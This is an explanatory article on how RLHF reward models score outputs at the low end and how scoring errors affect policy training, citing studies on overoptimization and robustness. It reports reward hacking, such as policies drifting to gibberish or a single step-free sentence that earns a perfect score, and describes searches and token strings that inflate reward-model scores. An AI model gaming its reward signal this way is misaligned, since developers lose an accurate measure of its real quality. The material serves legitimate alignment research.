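# Low-reward regions of learned reward models and their effect on training

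## Reward models, policies and what a minimum is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a language model that merely continues text into one that answers requests well. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers have people or other AI systems compare several outputs for the same prompt and pick the best one. The developers then train a neural network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. Next, they train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. At this stage the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives every possible action (here, every possible output) a probability.

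The reward model only approximates the judgement it stands in for. Most research on its errors concerns bad outputs that score too high. The low end of the scale raises separate questions about which outputs get the lowest scores, whether they deserve them, and how those scores affect a policy during training.

### Scores from comparisons

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the strengths of two contestants into a probability that one beats the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard version for language models. Write r(x, y) for the score of output y on prompt x. Then

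P(y₁ beats y₂ on prompt x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

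over all the comparisons, with y_w for the output that won and y_l for the one that lost. If the network puts the winner 1.5 above the loser, that comparison adds 0.20 to the sum; if it has them the wrong way round by the same margin, 1.70. OpenAI used this loss for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers there ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and every pair in a ranking counted as a comparison.

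The loss depends only on differences between the scores of outputs for the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every output for a prompt leaves those differences unchanged, along with the predicted probabilities and the loss. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. A score is therefore low only relative to the scores of other outputs for the same prompt. A negative score doesn't mean the output is bad, and zero has no special meaning.

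Developers choose a zero point for reward scores before they train the policy, but the choice is one of convenience and differs between systems. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that answers written by its labelers averaged 0. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), from an earlier OpenAI project, normalized the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's outputs. So a score of −2 from one system can't be compared with a −2 from the other. Even within one system, comparisons between outputs for the same prompt don't determine whether the worst output for one prompt is worse than the worst output for another.

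The choice of zero for learned scores matters when a developer mixes them with rewards set by hand, because the hand-set rewards stay fixed when the learned scores shift. Ziegler and colleagues wanted text continuations with a period in roughly the right place, and gave any continuation without one a fixed reward of −1. That was one standard deviation below the starting model's average score, so a continuation with a learned score of −2 would have got a better reward by dropping its period.

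### What the policy maximizes

Developers rarely let the policy chase the score alone. They add a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the model that training starts from. The usual objective, for each prompt, is to maximize

average of r(x, y) over the policy's outputs − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid and preserves variety in the outputs.

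This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that depends exponentially on its score. A constant added to all the scores multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by the same amount, so it drops out here as well.

Two properties of the formula matter at the low end. A low score shrinks an output's probability without ever bringing it to exactly zero. And an output that the reference policy never produces stays at zero however high its score. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes this kind of training as reweighting responses that the base model already supports. (Notation varies. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) a *large* β is what lets a small gap in scores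 shift a lot of probability, the reverse of the convention here.)

With β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for one of their summarization tasks, a score gap of 1 changes the odds between two outputs under the optimal policy by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Real training runs do not fully reach the optimal policy, though. In a test where the team could estimate that policy, a significant gap remained after two million sampled outputs, and longer training closed most of it.

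Training gets there by small steps, and the quantity that decides the direction of each step is the advantage: an output's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out the steps for a simplified policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. In the plainest case, where a change to one output's logit (its log-probability before normalization) leaves the other logits alone, each logit changes at the rate

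probability of the output × its advantage.

Outputs above the average gain, outputs below it lose, and outputs that the policy hardly ever produces barely move either way.

### A prompt with four outputs

Suppose the policy can produce only four outputs for some prompt. A is excellent, B is mediocre, C is poor but fluent, and D is gibberish. An output's true reward is the score it deserves by the standard the reward model is meant to capture. The average true reward under the reference policy is 0.10 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.4 − 0.29 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.185. The last column gives the optimal policy for β = 0.5 if the reward model scores every output correctly.

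| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Advantage at the start | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, excellent | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.815 | 0.339 |
| B, mediocre | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.215 | 0.612 |
| C, poor but fluent | 0.29 | −0.5 | −0.685 | 0.049 |
| D, gibberish | 0.01 | −1.0 | −1.185 | 0.0006 |

The average true reward at the optimum is 0.56, three times its initial value. B still has the largest share because, at this β, the reward isn't strong enough to outweigh B's sixfold initial advantage.

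### Minima, and things that resemble them

The global minimum of a reward model, for a given prompt, is the output it scores lowest among those under consideration. With correct scores, that is D. Ziegler and colleagues had their policy write continuations of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10¹¹³ continuations, too many to score. Any "lowest-scoring output" that a researcher reports is therefore the lowest in some sample or the lowest that some search found.

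A local minimum is an output with a lower score than all similar outputs. Text has no built-in measure of similarity, so finding a local minimum requires choosing which outputs count as similar, such as all versions that differ by one word. A sound answer could be a local minimum because a phrase lowers its score, and still score far above gibberish.

Neither definition implies an error. D is the global minimum, and its low score is correct. A score is falsely low when it is well below the output's true reward. Because of the free constant, this comparison only makes sense after aligning the two scales, for instance by giving them the same average over a set of outputs the reward model is known to score accurately. If the reward model gave A a score of 0.2, the score would be falsely low, but A would not be a minimum of either kind. The two overlap when a good output scores at or near the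 bottom, and this is the troublesome case.

The word "minimum" has a second meaning in this literature. Training a network searches for a minimum of its *loss*, which is a function of the network's weights, while the reward minimum is a property of outputs. A developer who trains a policy by minimizing a loss typically uses the negative of the reward, so the lowest loss corresponds to the highest reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) uses "local minimum" in the loss sense, for a place where developers want training to settle, with walls around it to keep the optimizer in, and nothing it describes this way has a low reward.

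Training can also stall, which is a separate problem. Shang and colleagues prove that outputs with middling reward can attract probability and delay progress for an arbitrarily long time. In the example with four outputs, A's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.10 × 0.815 = 0.08 and B's at 0.60 × 0.215 = 0.13. B is the worse answer, but its logit grows faster because the policy produces it more often. A policy that concentrates its probability on B has stalled, even though B's reward was above average from the start.

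### Ordinary reward hacking

In the familiar form of reward hacking, a bad output gets a falsely high score, so training makes it more likely. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the KL penalty, on a reward from a classifier of positive reviews, it produced strings like "flowed instantly easily easily easily". In the four-output example, if the reward model scores D at 3.0 and the other outputs correctly, then with β = 0.5 gibberish goes from 1% to 65% of the policy's outputs. The average learned reward rises, while the average true reward falls from 0.185 to −0.45.

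*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how overoptimization develops. Because human labels are expensive, the study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed d(α − β′d) when they drew n outputs and kept the one with the highest learned score, and d(α − β′ log d) under reinforcement learning. Here α and β′ are fitted constants, and β′ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β′). Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold scores. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this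 could depend on their training settings. They attributed most of the decline in gold score to outputs unlike those the reward model had trained on.

### In what sense could anyone exploit a minimum?

Reward hacking happens because training moves the policy toward outputs that the reward model wrongly scores high, but training moves the policy away from outputs with low scores. D has the most negative advantage in the table, so training pushes its logit down, and it does the same to a good output with a wrongly low score. Because a policy that maximizes reward avoids minima, they seem to offer nothing to exploit, and Shang and colleagues class most falsely low scores as benign.

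Formal definitions of hacking are wider than that intuition. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order. The definition is symmetric, so it does not distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the same idea to learned models of how an environment behaves. But being unhackable is a very demanding standard. Skalse and colleagues show that, if every possible policy counts, two reward functions meet it only in the trivial cases where one is constant or both rank all policies identically. Hackability is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a particular error does. That depends on what happens to the policy, and there are three quite different possibilities.

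**A falsely low score can make the policy avoid a good output.** If the reward model scores A at −1.0 and the other outputs correctly, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 produces A 0.9% of the time, compared with 34% under correct scores. It produces B 92% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.34, which is higher than the starting policy's 0.185 but well below the 0.56 that correct scores would have given.

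Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. The learned reward is hackable in Skalse's sense, since it ranks "always B" above "always A". *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a stricter definition. The learned reward must correlate with the true one on the starting policy's behaviour, and optimizing it must reduce the true reward below the starting policy's. The correlation here is about 0.3, so the first condition holds. The second fails because, even with no KL penalty, the policy would end up on B, with a true reward of 0.4.

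The damage is worse if the starting policy was good. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, separate "Type I" reward hacking, in which poor outputs look good, from "Type II", in which decent outputs look bad and the starting model deteriorates. Both result from thin data, since a good output that appears in only a few comparisons may lose them by chance. They construct a case with three possible outputs in which the starting policy is already the best available. They prove that several popular methods then lose more than 0.1 of true reward with a probability of at least about 10%, however many comparisons there are. These methods belong to the Direct Preference Optimization family, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The proof does not establish how often this failure occurs in practice. Several of the methods include a penalty for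 drifting, so that penalty does not guarantee protection.

**Low scores on some outputs can increase the probability of other bad outputs.** Suppose the prompt is a medical question, A and B both mention a dose, and a safety filter sets the reward of any answer with a dose in it to −1.0. C is a fluent evasion with no dose, and keeps its correct score of −0.5. The average learned reward of the starting policy is now −0.855, so C has a positive advantage. At β = 0.5 its share goes from 29% to 53%, and the average true reward drops to −0.04. C gains probability because the filter lowered the scores of A and B, so checking C's own score would not reveal the problem.

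**The direction of optimization can be reversed.** If training or a search procedure lowers the learned reward, by mistake or on purpose, it moves toward the minimum. This happened when a bug flipped the sign of the reward in one of Ziegler and colleagues' own runs. It is the only one of the three cases in which the policy is pushed toward the low-scoring region, and it requires no error in the reward model. A reward model that recognizes terrible outputs more accurately leads the policy to them more reliably. Laidlaw and colleagues consider optimizing the negative of the true reward and conclude that it is arguably not reward hacking, because a reversed reward was never a reasonable stand-in for the true one. Their definition excludes it through the correlation requirement, because flipping the sign of an accurate reward model makes its correlation with the true reward negative before training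 begins.

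## What preference data leave undetermined about scores elsewhere

Developers train a reward model on a finite set of comparisons, but the policy can produce outputs that nobody compared. The reward model also scores these outputs, and the comparisons put very few limits on those scores.

### What the loss constrains

Suppose labelers compare outputs A, B and C from the four-output example and never see D. The loss has one term per comparison, and each term contains the scores of the two outputs compared. D's score appears in none of them, so the loss would be the same whether D scored 50 or −50. If the reward model were a table with a separate entry for every output, training would leave D's entry at its initial value. In a neural network, all scores depend on the same weights, so fitting A, B and C also changes D's score. Where it ends up depends on the network's design, its initial weights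 and how D resembles the other outputs, but not on any evidence about D itself. Two reward models can therefore agree on every training comparison and still disagree about D, a problem known as underspecification. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models with the same training data can behave very differently once the inputs shift.

Even when labelers have compared two outputs with others, the data can leave the gap between those two outputs' scores undetermined. If labelers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the data determine only the gap within each pair. The scores of C and D can rise or fall together, even past those of A and B, without changing how well the model fits the data. Each prompt therefore has one free constant for every group of outputs linked by comparisons, instead of a single constant for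 all its outputs.

Preference data set no lower limit on the score of an output that loses every comparison. A comparison's contribution to the training loss shrinks as the winner's lead grows but never reaches zero, so lowering the loser's score always improves the fit. The score stays finite only because training stops and because other outputs share the same weights. A good output can also lose every comparison by chance. In the example, A's true score is 0.6 higher than B's, which gives A a 65% chance of winning each comparison. If the data contain three comparisons between them, A has about a 4% chance of losing all three, and training then pushes its score down with no comparison to push it back up. Similarly, training keeps raising the score of an output that wins all its comparisons.

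Researchers noticed early that learned reward functions could give scores that are too high outside their training data. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei mostly discuss a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, collecting points without finishing the race. The game's designers had set that score, but Clark and Amodei also considered inferring a reward function for a new game from many similar games. They warned that adversarial examples in the network could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. They did not mention unnatural regions of low reward.

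### Low training error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves theorems about when a reward model with low training error can still lead to a bad policy. In the paper's setting, developers train a reward model until its average error on the training distribution, measured as a fraction of the true reward's range, falls below some ε. They then find a policy that is optimal for the learned reward, with or without a penalty for drifting. The policy's regret is its shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy, scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A training distribution counts as safe, for a given ε and regret limit L, if *every* reward model with error below ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

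If every output has a nonzero probability in the training data, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe, but ε has to shrink along with the probability of the rarest output. Ziegler and colleagues' policy can produce about 10¹¹³ continuations, so the rarest has a probability of at most about 10⁻¹¹³. No developer could train a reward model to that precision.

For a fixed ε, an average error below ε on the training data doesn't guarantee that the learned reward's optimal policy has low regret. If a policy has regret of at least L and its outputs have a total probability below ε in the training data, a learned reward can match the true reward everywhere else but score those outputs slightly above all others. Because the outputs are so rare, the average error stays below ε, yet the optimal policy produces only them. Collecting different data doesn't always help. If there are more than 1/ε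 policies with regret of at least L, and no two share any outputs, then under any training distribution at least one policy's outputs must have a total probability below ε. With ε = 0.01, 101 such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues think this is realistic for chatbots because a harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space.

They also prove a version for standard RLHF with a KL penalty, where the comparisons come from the reference policy. This version holds when every prompt has some bad answer with a low enough probability under that policy.

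A construction with two answers shows why the penalty isn't enough. A user asks for something dangerous. The reference policy refuses almost every time, and refusal has a true reward of 1. With a probability of one in a million, it gives a harmful answer in an odd style, with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores the refusal correctly but gives the harmful answer 2.6. With β = 0.1, the odds of the harmful answer under the optimal policy are

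10⁻⁶ × exp((2.6 − 1)/0.1) ≈ 9 to 1.

The policy gives the harmful answer about 90% of the time. Its average true reward falls from almost 1 to −0.8, a regret of 0.9. The reward model's average error is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, and only about two in a million random pairs contain both answers. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of containing no such pair.

The problem gets worse as the harmful answer becomes rarer. To overcome the penalty, the harmful answer's false score has to exceed the refusal's score by roughly β · log(1/p), where p is the harmful answer's probability under the reference policy. This margin grows slowly as p falls. With β = 0.1, an answer a thousand times rarer needs a score only 0.69 higher. But the error's contribution to the average is multiplied by p, so it shrinks almost a thousandfold.

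These are worst-case results, so a distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits the data, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues point out that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they leave open how many real failures have this cause. For training without a penalty, they also derive an exact test of safety, a set of linear inequalities that the distribution must satisfy. But computing the inequalities requires the true reward, and developers use a reward model because they don't have it.

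### Does it work for scores that are too low?

Half of the argument also applies when the reward model scores an answer too low. If the rare answer is excellent and its score is 3.6 too low, the average error is the same 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, and nothing in the data prevents that mistake either.

The same argument does not apply to good answers that score too low. One overrated bad answer is enough to draw the policy to it, but when a good answer is underrated, the policy falls back on the next best one. To produce a regret of 0.9 by lowering scores alone, the reward model would have to underrate *every* answer better than the bad one, including the answers that the reference policy gives all the time. Those appear throughout the training data, so underrating them would greatly increase the training loss.

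The KL penalty reduces the damage further. Suppose the usual answer has a true reward of 0.4, and an excellent answer has a true reward of 1.0 but a probability of only one in a million under the reference policy. With correct scores and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would give the excellent answer only 0.04% of the time. Scoring that answer −1,000 instead lowers the average true reward by about 0.00024.

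The exception is prompts where all the good answers are rare, such as a maths problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts. A reward model can then score every correct solution too low without much training error, which leaves the trained policy with no decent alternative. Its regret will be high because it fails to improve, but it doesn't become worse than the reference policy, whereas it did when the harmful answer scored too high.

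Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a similar asymmetry for best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N outputs and keeps the one with the best score. They treat the reward model as a judge that accepts or rejects. Let p be the fraction of outputs that are correct and f the fraction of wrong outputs that the judge accepts. If it also accepts every correct output, the accuracy of the final choice approaches

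p / (p + (1 − p)f)

as N grows. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.2, that's 68%, and further samples don't raise it. Now suppose the judge accepts no wrong outputs but rejects half of the correct ones. Accuracy approaches 100%, and 20 samples already include an accepted answer 96% of the time. But this depends on the judge accepting at least some correct answers to the problem at hand. If it rejects all of them, for instance because they use an unfamiliar method, more samples don't help.

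### Which errors do new labels reach?

How long an error lasts is a separate question from how much harm it does. Developers often repeat the whole process by sampling outputs from the trained policy, collecting new comparisons, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. There is a simple argument, with four premises, that this cycle should fix falsely high scores much faster than falsely low ones.

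1. New comparisons cover the outputs that the current policy produces.
2. Training makes outputs with falsely high scores more common, so labelers soon see them and mark them down.
3. Training makes outputs with falsely low scores rarer, so labelers seldom see them.
4. A wrong score gets corrected only if labels reach that output or others like it.

If all four hold, falsely low scores will survive rounds of labelling that remove the falsely high ones.

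In the four-output example with β = 0.5, D's false score of 3.0 made gibberish 65% of the policy's outputs, so about 456 of every 1,000 random pairs would compare it with a different output, and labelers would notice. A's false score of −1.0 cut A's share to 0.9%, so only 18 pairs in 1,000 would compare A with a different output, down from 180 under the reference policy. That may still be enough to correct the score. But with β = 0.1, A's share drops to about one in seven million, and labelers would have to go through 3.6 million pairs, on average, to see A once.

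The same arithmetic shows a weakness in premise 2. With β = 0.1 and a score of 3.0 for D, the policy almost always produces D, which is gibberish. Nearly every pair then contains two copies of D, and a choice between them provides no information about how D compares with A. Labelers can correct an output's falsely high score only while the policy still produces other outputs to compare it with.

Premise 4 is also doubtful, because the reward model uses the same weights to score A and B. Labels on B might happen to raise A's score because the two answers have something in common, or happen to lower it. If developers keep the old data, the argument also doesn't apply to outputs that were common at the start. A appears in 180 of every 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, so a reward model that trains on those pairs again should score A roughly correctly. The outputs at risk are good ones that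 were rare from the start.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the cycle for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. As in Gao and colleagues' study, a "gold" model, here with 7 billion parameters, replaced human labelers. In each round the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them.

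The results support the first half of the argument, since the learned scores came closer to the gold scores over the rounds on the outputs that the policies produced. After one round, policies that moved far from the starting model (a KL divergence above about 200) ended with negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies that started afresh each round still had positive gold scores at the same distance. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained with every method tested. In every round, the distributions of learned and gold scores began to separate again once the policy had moved well beyond the outputs in its training data.

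Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they restarted the policy from the original model in each round. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. They blame a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy's outputs had become too uniform.

Wolf and colleagues compared learned and gold scores on outputs that their policies produced. If a falsely low score had led a policy to stop producing an output, that output would be missing from the comparison, so the narrowing gap between the scores doesn't show how many errors of this kind the reward model made.

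Training the reward model on the data from every round gave the best policies. A mixture of data from all rounds, cut down to a constant size, did only slightly better than the newest data alone. If old comparisons were valuable mainly because they cover outputs that later policies have abandoned, the mixture should have captured more of the benefit of using all the data. Most of the gain seems to have come from having more data. This evidence is indirect, and gold scores measure the effect only roughly, because a policy can have a high gold score while missing some good outputs.

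### Sampling more widely

Developers don't have to take comparisons from the trained policy alone. If one output in each pair comes from the reference policy, about 10% of pairs will test A regardless of what training did to it. They can also sample at a higher temperature, a setting that flattens the policy's distribution. For whole outputs, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so A would go from one in seven million to one in 2,700. (Language models apply temperature to each token, so the real effect differs.)

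This works well for an answer like A, but less well for good outputs that were always rare. Most unusual outputs with low scores are bad, so a labeler who reads text from a high-temperature policy will spend nearly all of the time confirming that the low scores are correct.

A targeted search is more efficient. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) search separately for answers that score too low and answers that score too high. To find falsely low scores, they start with a policy that normally writes good answers. At each step, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search favors those that give a low learned reward, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. The resulting answer should be good, because it comes from that policy, but score badly. To find falsely high scores, they use a policy trained on flipped preferences and favor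 tokens that raise the reward.

The experiments used two safety datasets and reward models built on Mistral 7B, and Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked that the "good" answers were good. An error was a good variant that scored below the original bad answer, or a bad variant that scored above the original good one. The search found errors of both kinds. Two simpler methods, random edits and prompts that ask a language model to vary particular attributes, found many falsely high scores but failed on falsely low ones. Neither method uses the reward model during its search.

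Falsely low scores therefore exist near ordinary good answers, but finding them requires a deliberate search for low scores. This search is the reversed optimization described earlier, used here for a useful purpose. It removes premise 1, because the policy under training no longer determines which outputs get labels. However, it relies on the starting policy and the AI judges to recognize a good answer, and they may make the same errors as the reward model.

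The design of some correction methods makes the imbalance worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) has a language model read groups of outputs, labelled as higher-scored or lower-scored, and list flaws found only in the higher-scored ones. Each flaw becomes a penalty. The instructions warn against penalizing genuine quality and allow an empty list, but they never ask for merits in the lower-scored outputs, so the method has no way to raise a falsely low score.

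### How far do scores move near the data?

The theorems allow erratic scores where preference data are sparse, but they don't establish that real reward models produce them. Robustness studies offer some evidence by making small edits to outputs of known quality and measuring how the scores change.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score a better answer above a worse one. The edits, which include paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks, renamed variables in code and distracting comments, should leave the correct ranking unchanged. All ten reward models tested lost accuracy, and on some edits they did worse than chance. In RewardBench's maths problems, the better answers always put the result in a box and the worse ones always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy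 from over 95% to as low as 73%.

When ranking accuracy drops, the better answer may have lost points or the worse one may have gained them, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which. Wu and colleagues also report the raw scores. With the swapped formats, correct solutions scored much lower and wrong ones scored higher, which is evidence that a change of format alone can produce both falsely low and falsely high scores. The other edits also caused large changes in raw scores, sometimes without changing the ranking. Some of those changes may be justified, because a text full of typos is arguably worse.

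Wu's team then trained a reward model with an extra term in the loss:

α · (score of an answer − score of its paraphrase)², with α = 10.

The term treats scores that are too high and too low alike. If a paraphrase scores too low, training raises its score toward the original's, without a new human label and even if no policy would produce the paraphrase. This avoids the visiting problem, but only for outputs close to ones that already have accurate scores. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

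| RewardBench category | Original text, standard training | Original text, paraphrase term | Edited text, standard training | Edited text, paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Accuracy on edited text improved in three of the four categories, including on edits that look nothing like paraphrases, but accuracy on the original text fell in all four. When each reward model was used to pick the best of 64 answers, or to pick such answers as training data, an AI judge preferred the results from the model trained with the paraphrase term in up to 59% of cases.

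Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found less benefit from training on paraphrases. They took 100 prompts whose answers every model had initially ranked correctly. For each prompt, an automated search edited each of the three worse answers until it outscored the better one or the search reached 512 steps. Against a reward model with 3 billion parameters, simple character and word edits succeeded 93.3% of the time and plausible word swaps 99.3%. After training on paraphrases, the rates were 92.7% and 98.7%. A combination of other training methods lowered the rate for character and word edits to 62.7%, but the rate for word swaps only to 97.0%.

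The conflict with *reWordBench* is smaller than it appears, because Wu applies the same predetermined edits to every model, whereas Tamber's search continues until it finds a weakness in the particular model being tested. Paraphrase training seems to help with accidental variation but do little against a targeted search, which a policy in training resembles.

Tamber's study measured only falsely high scores. Its other test inserted an unrelated sentence into the better answer and counted any increase in score as a failure, which happened 2.33% of the time. In the remaining cases the score fell or stayed the same, and the study did not check whether it fell too far. Several of the training methods are also one-sided. They penalize a reward model for scoring an edited text above the original, but not for scoring it far below. A reward model could avoid the penalty by giving very low scores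 to good answers with typos.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) examined process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They measured score changes in both directions and found that rephrasing, padding, shortening or reordering a solution lowered its score by an average of only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Large falsely low scores therefore look uncommon for this kind of edit. The models were much worse at lowering scores when they should have. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into the reasoning, one model's score dropped by 0.78 on average, but another's dropped by only 0.15.

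The paper also describes "flat, exploitable plateaus" of high reward. Tiwari and colleagues searched for a string of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions when added to them. With the smallest of three models, the average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954, and the same string raised the scores of eight other solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. They then varied the string slightly and measured the volume under the resulting surface of scores. It was 1.495 around the optimized string and 0.689 around random tokens, so the high scores didn't depend on the exact wording. The search was much less effective on the two larger models. They did not look for plateaus of low reward.

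Finally, they trained policies on these scores. With one reward model, the score rose above 0.8 while accuracy on competition maths problems never passed 4%. The other reward model scored a solution by its worst step, and the policy trained on it learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, then stop. That sentence got a perfect score, which further steps could only have lowered, so penalizing wrong steps led to solutions with no steps. New comparisons drawn from this policy would compare that sentence with itself.

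## What measured reward models score lowest

If an answer may contain only one token, a researcher can score every possible answer and find the lowest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

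Nine of the ten reward models came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. The largest had 27 billion. Five developers built the ten models from two families of language models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. The Gemma vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and the Llama vocabulary about 128,000. These tokens include words and pieces of words in many languages, code fragments, emoji and control markers. Few of them would make a sensible answer, and labelers have probably never compared most of them, so the preference data did little to constrain their scores directly.

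### A crowded floor and a long upper tail

The ten models use very different scales. One model's average score was −30.4 and another's was 16.6, but the difference means little because each model's zero point is arbitrary. All ten score distributions had positive skew, meaning that most tokens bunch toward the lower end while a few score far higher. Skewness ranged from 0.07, which is almost symmetric, to 1.76.

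Christian and colleagues also give the highest and lowest token scores for two small models from the same developer. Readers can use these scores with the published averages and variances to see how far each extreme lies from the average.

| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −5.3 | −6.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Highest score | 4.6 | 3.4 |
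| Lowest score | −9.6 | −11.4 |
| Highest token, standard deviations above average | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Lowest token, standard deviations below average | 3.1 | 2.9 |

(The averages and standard deviations cover only tokens that both vocabularies contain, so the distances are approximate.)

If 256,000 scores followed a normal distribution, the highest and lowest would typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. The Gemma-based model's highest-scoring token is well beyond that distance, while its lowest-scoring token is closer to the mean. The 22 lowest-scoring one-token answers to this prompt all score between −9.25 and −9.63, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the highest of them has only a 59% chance of being preferred to the lowest.

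The lowest score is much further from the best token's score than from the average token's. The average token is already a terrible answer, since most of the vocabulary has nothing to do with the question. The score drops 9.8 points from the best token to the average one and another 4.3 from there to the worst, so the average token is already about 70% of the way down. A gap of 4.3 points is still large under the training loss, which would give the average token a 98.7% chance of beating the worst one. The standard deviations don't measure whether any of these scores are correct. They also depend on the vocabulary, because a tokenizer with more code fragments would have a different average.

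Christian and colleagues then checked whether the scores distinguish among bad answers as finely as among good ones. They used two lists of words that experts had rated for emotional tone, and fitted separate lines to the positive and negative words. In eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with tone among the positive words than among the negative ones. When "best" replaced "greatest" in the prompt, nine models showed this pattern.

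Reward models seem to make finer distinctions among words that suit the question, and to give unsuitable answers similar scores whatever their tone. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?", negative words scored higher and the line was steeper among them on average, which suggests that the models can tell degrees of badness apart. The distribution as a whole still had a long upper tail. The evidence is modest, since only five of the ten models had a steeper line for negative words on this prompt.

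The paper suggests that the usual labeling question may be part of the cause. Labelers are asked which answer is better, and psychologists have found that people pay more attention to drawbacks when asked which of two options to reject. But with only two answers, choosing the better one also identifies the worse one, so the wording can matter only if it changes which answer labelers pick. The study did not test whether it does.

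### Two models with different lowest tokens

The Gemma-based model's 22 lowest-scoring tokens are mostly words for violence and crime, slurs, profanity and terms for groups of people. The list also includes "pathologist", just above "killers". In contrast, 18 of the Llama-based model's 22 lowest-scoring tokens are code fragments, including the lowest, ".assertFalse", a command from software testing. The other four are a word for sexual violence, "jihadists", and "homosexual" in the singular and plural.

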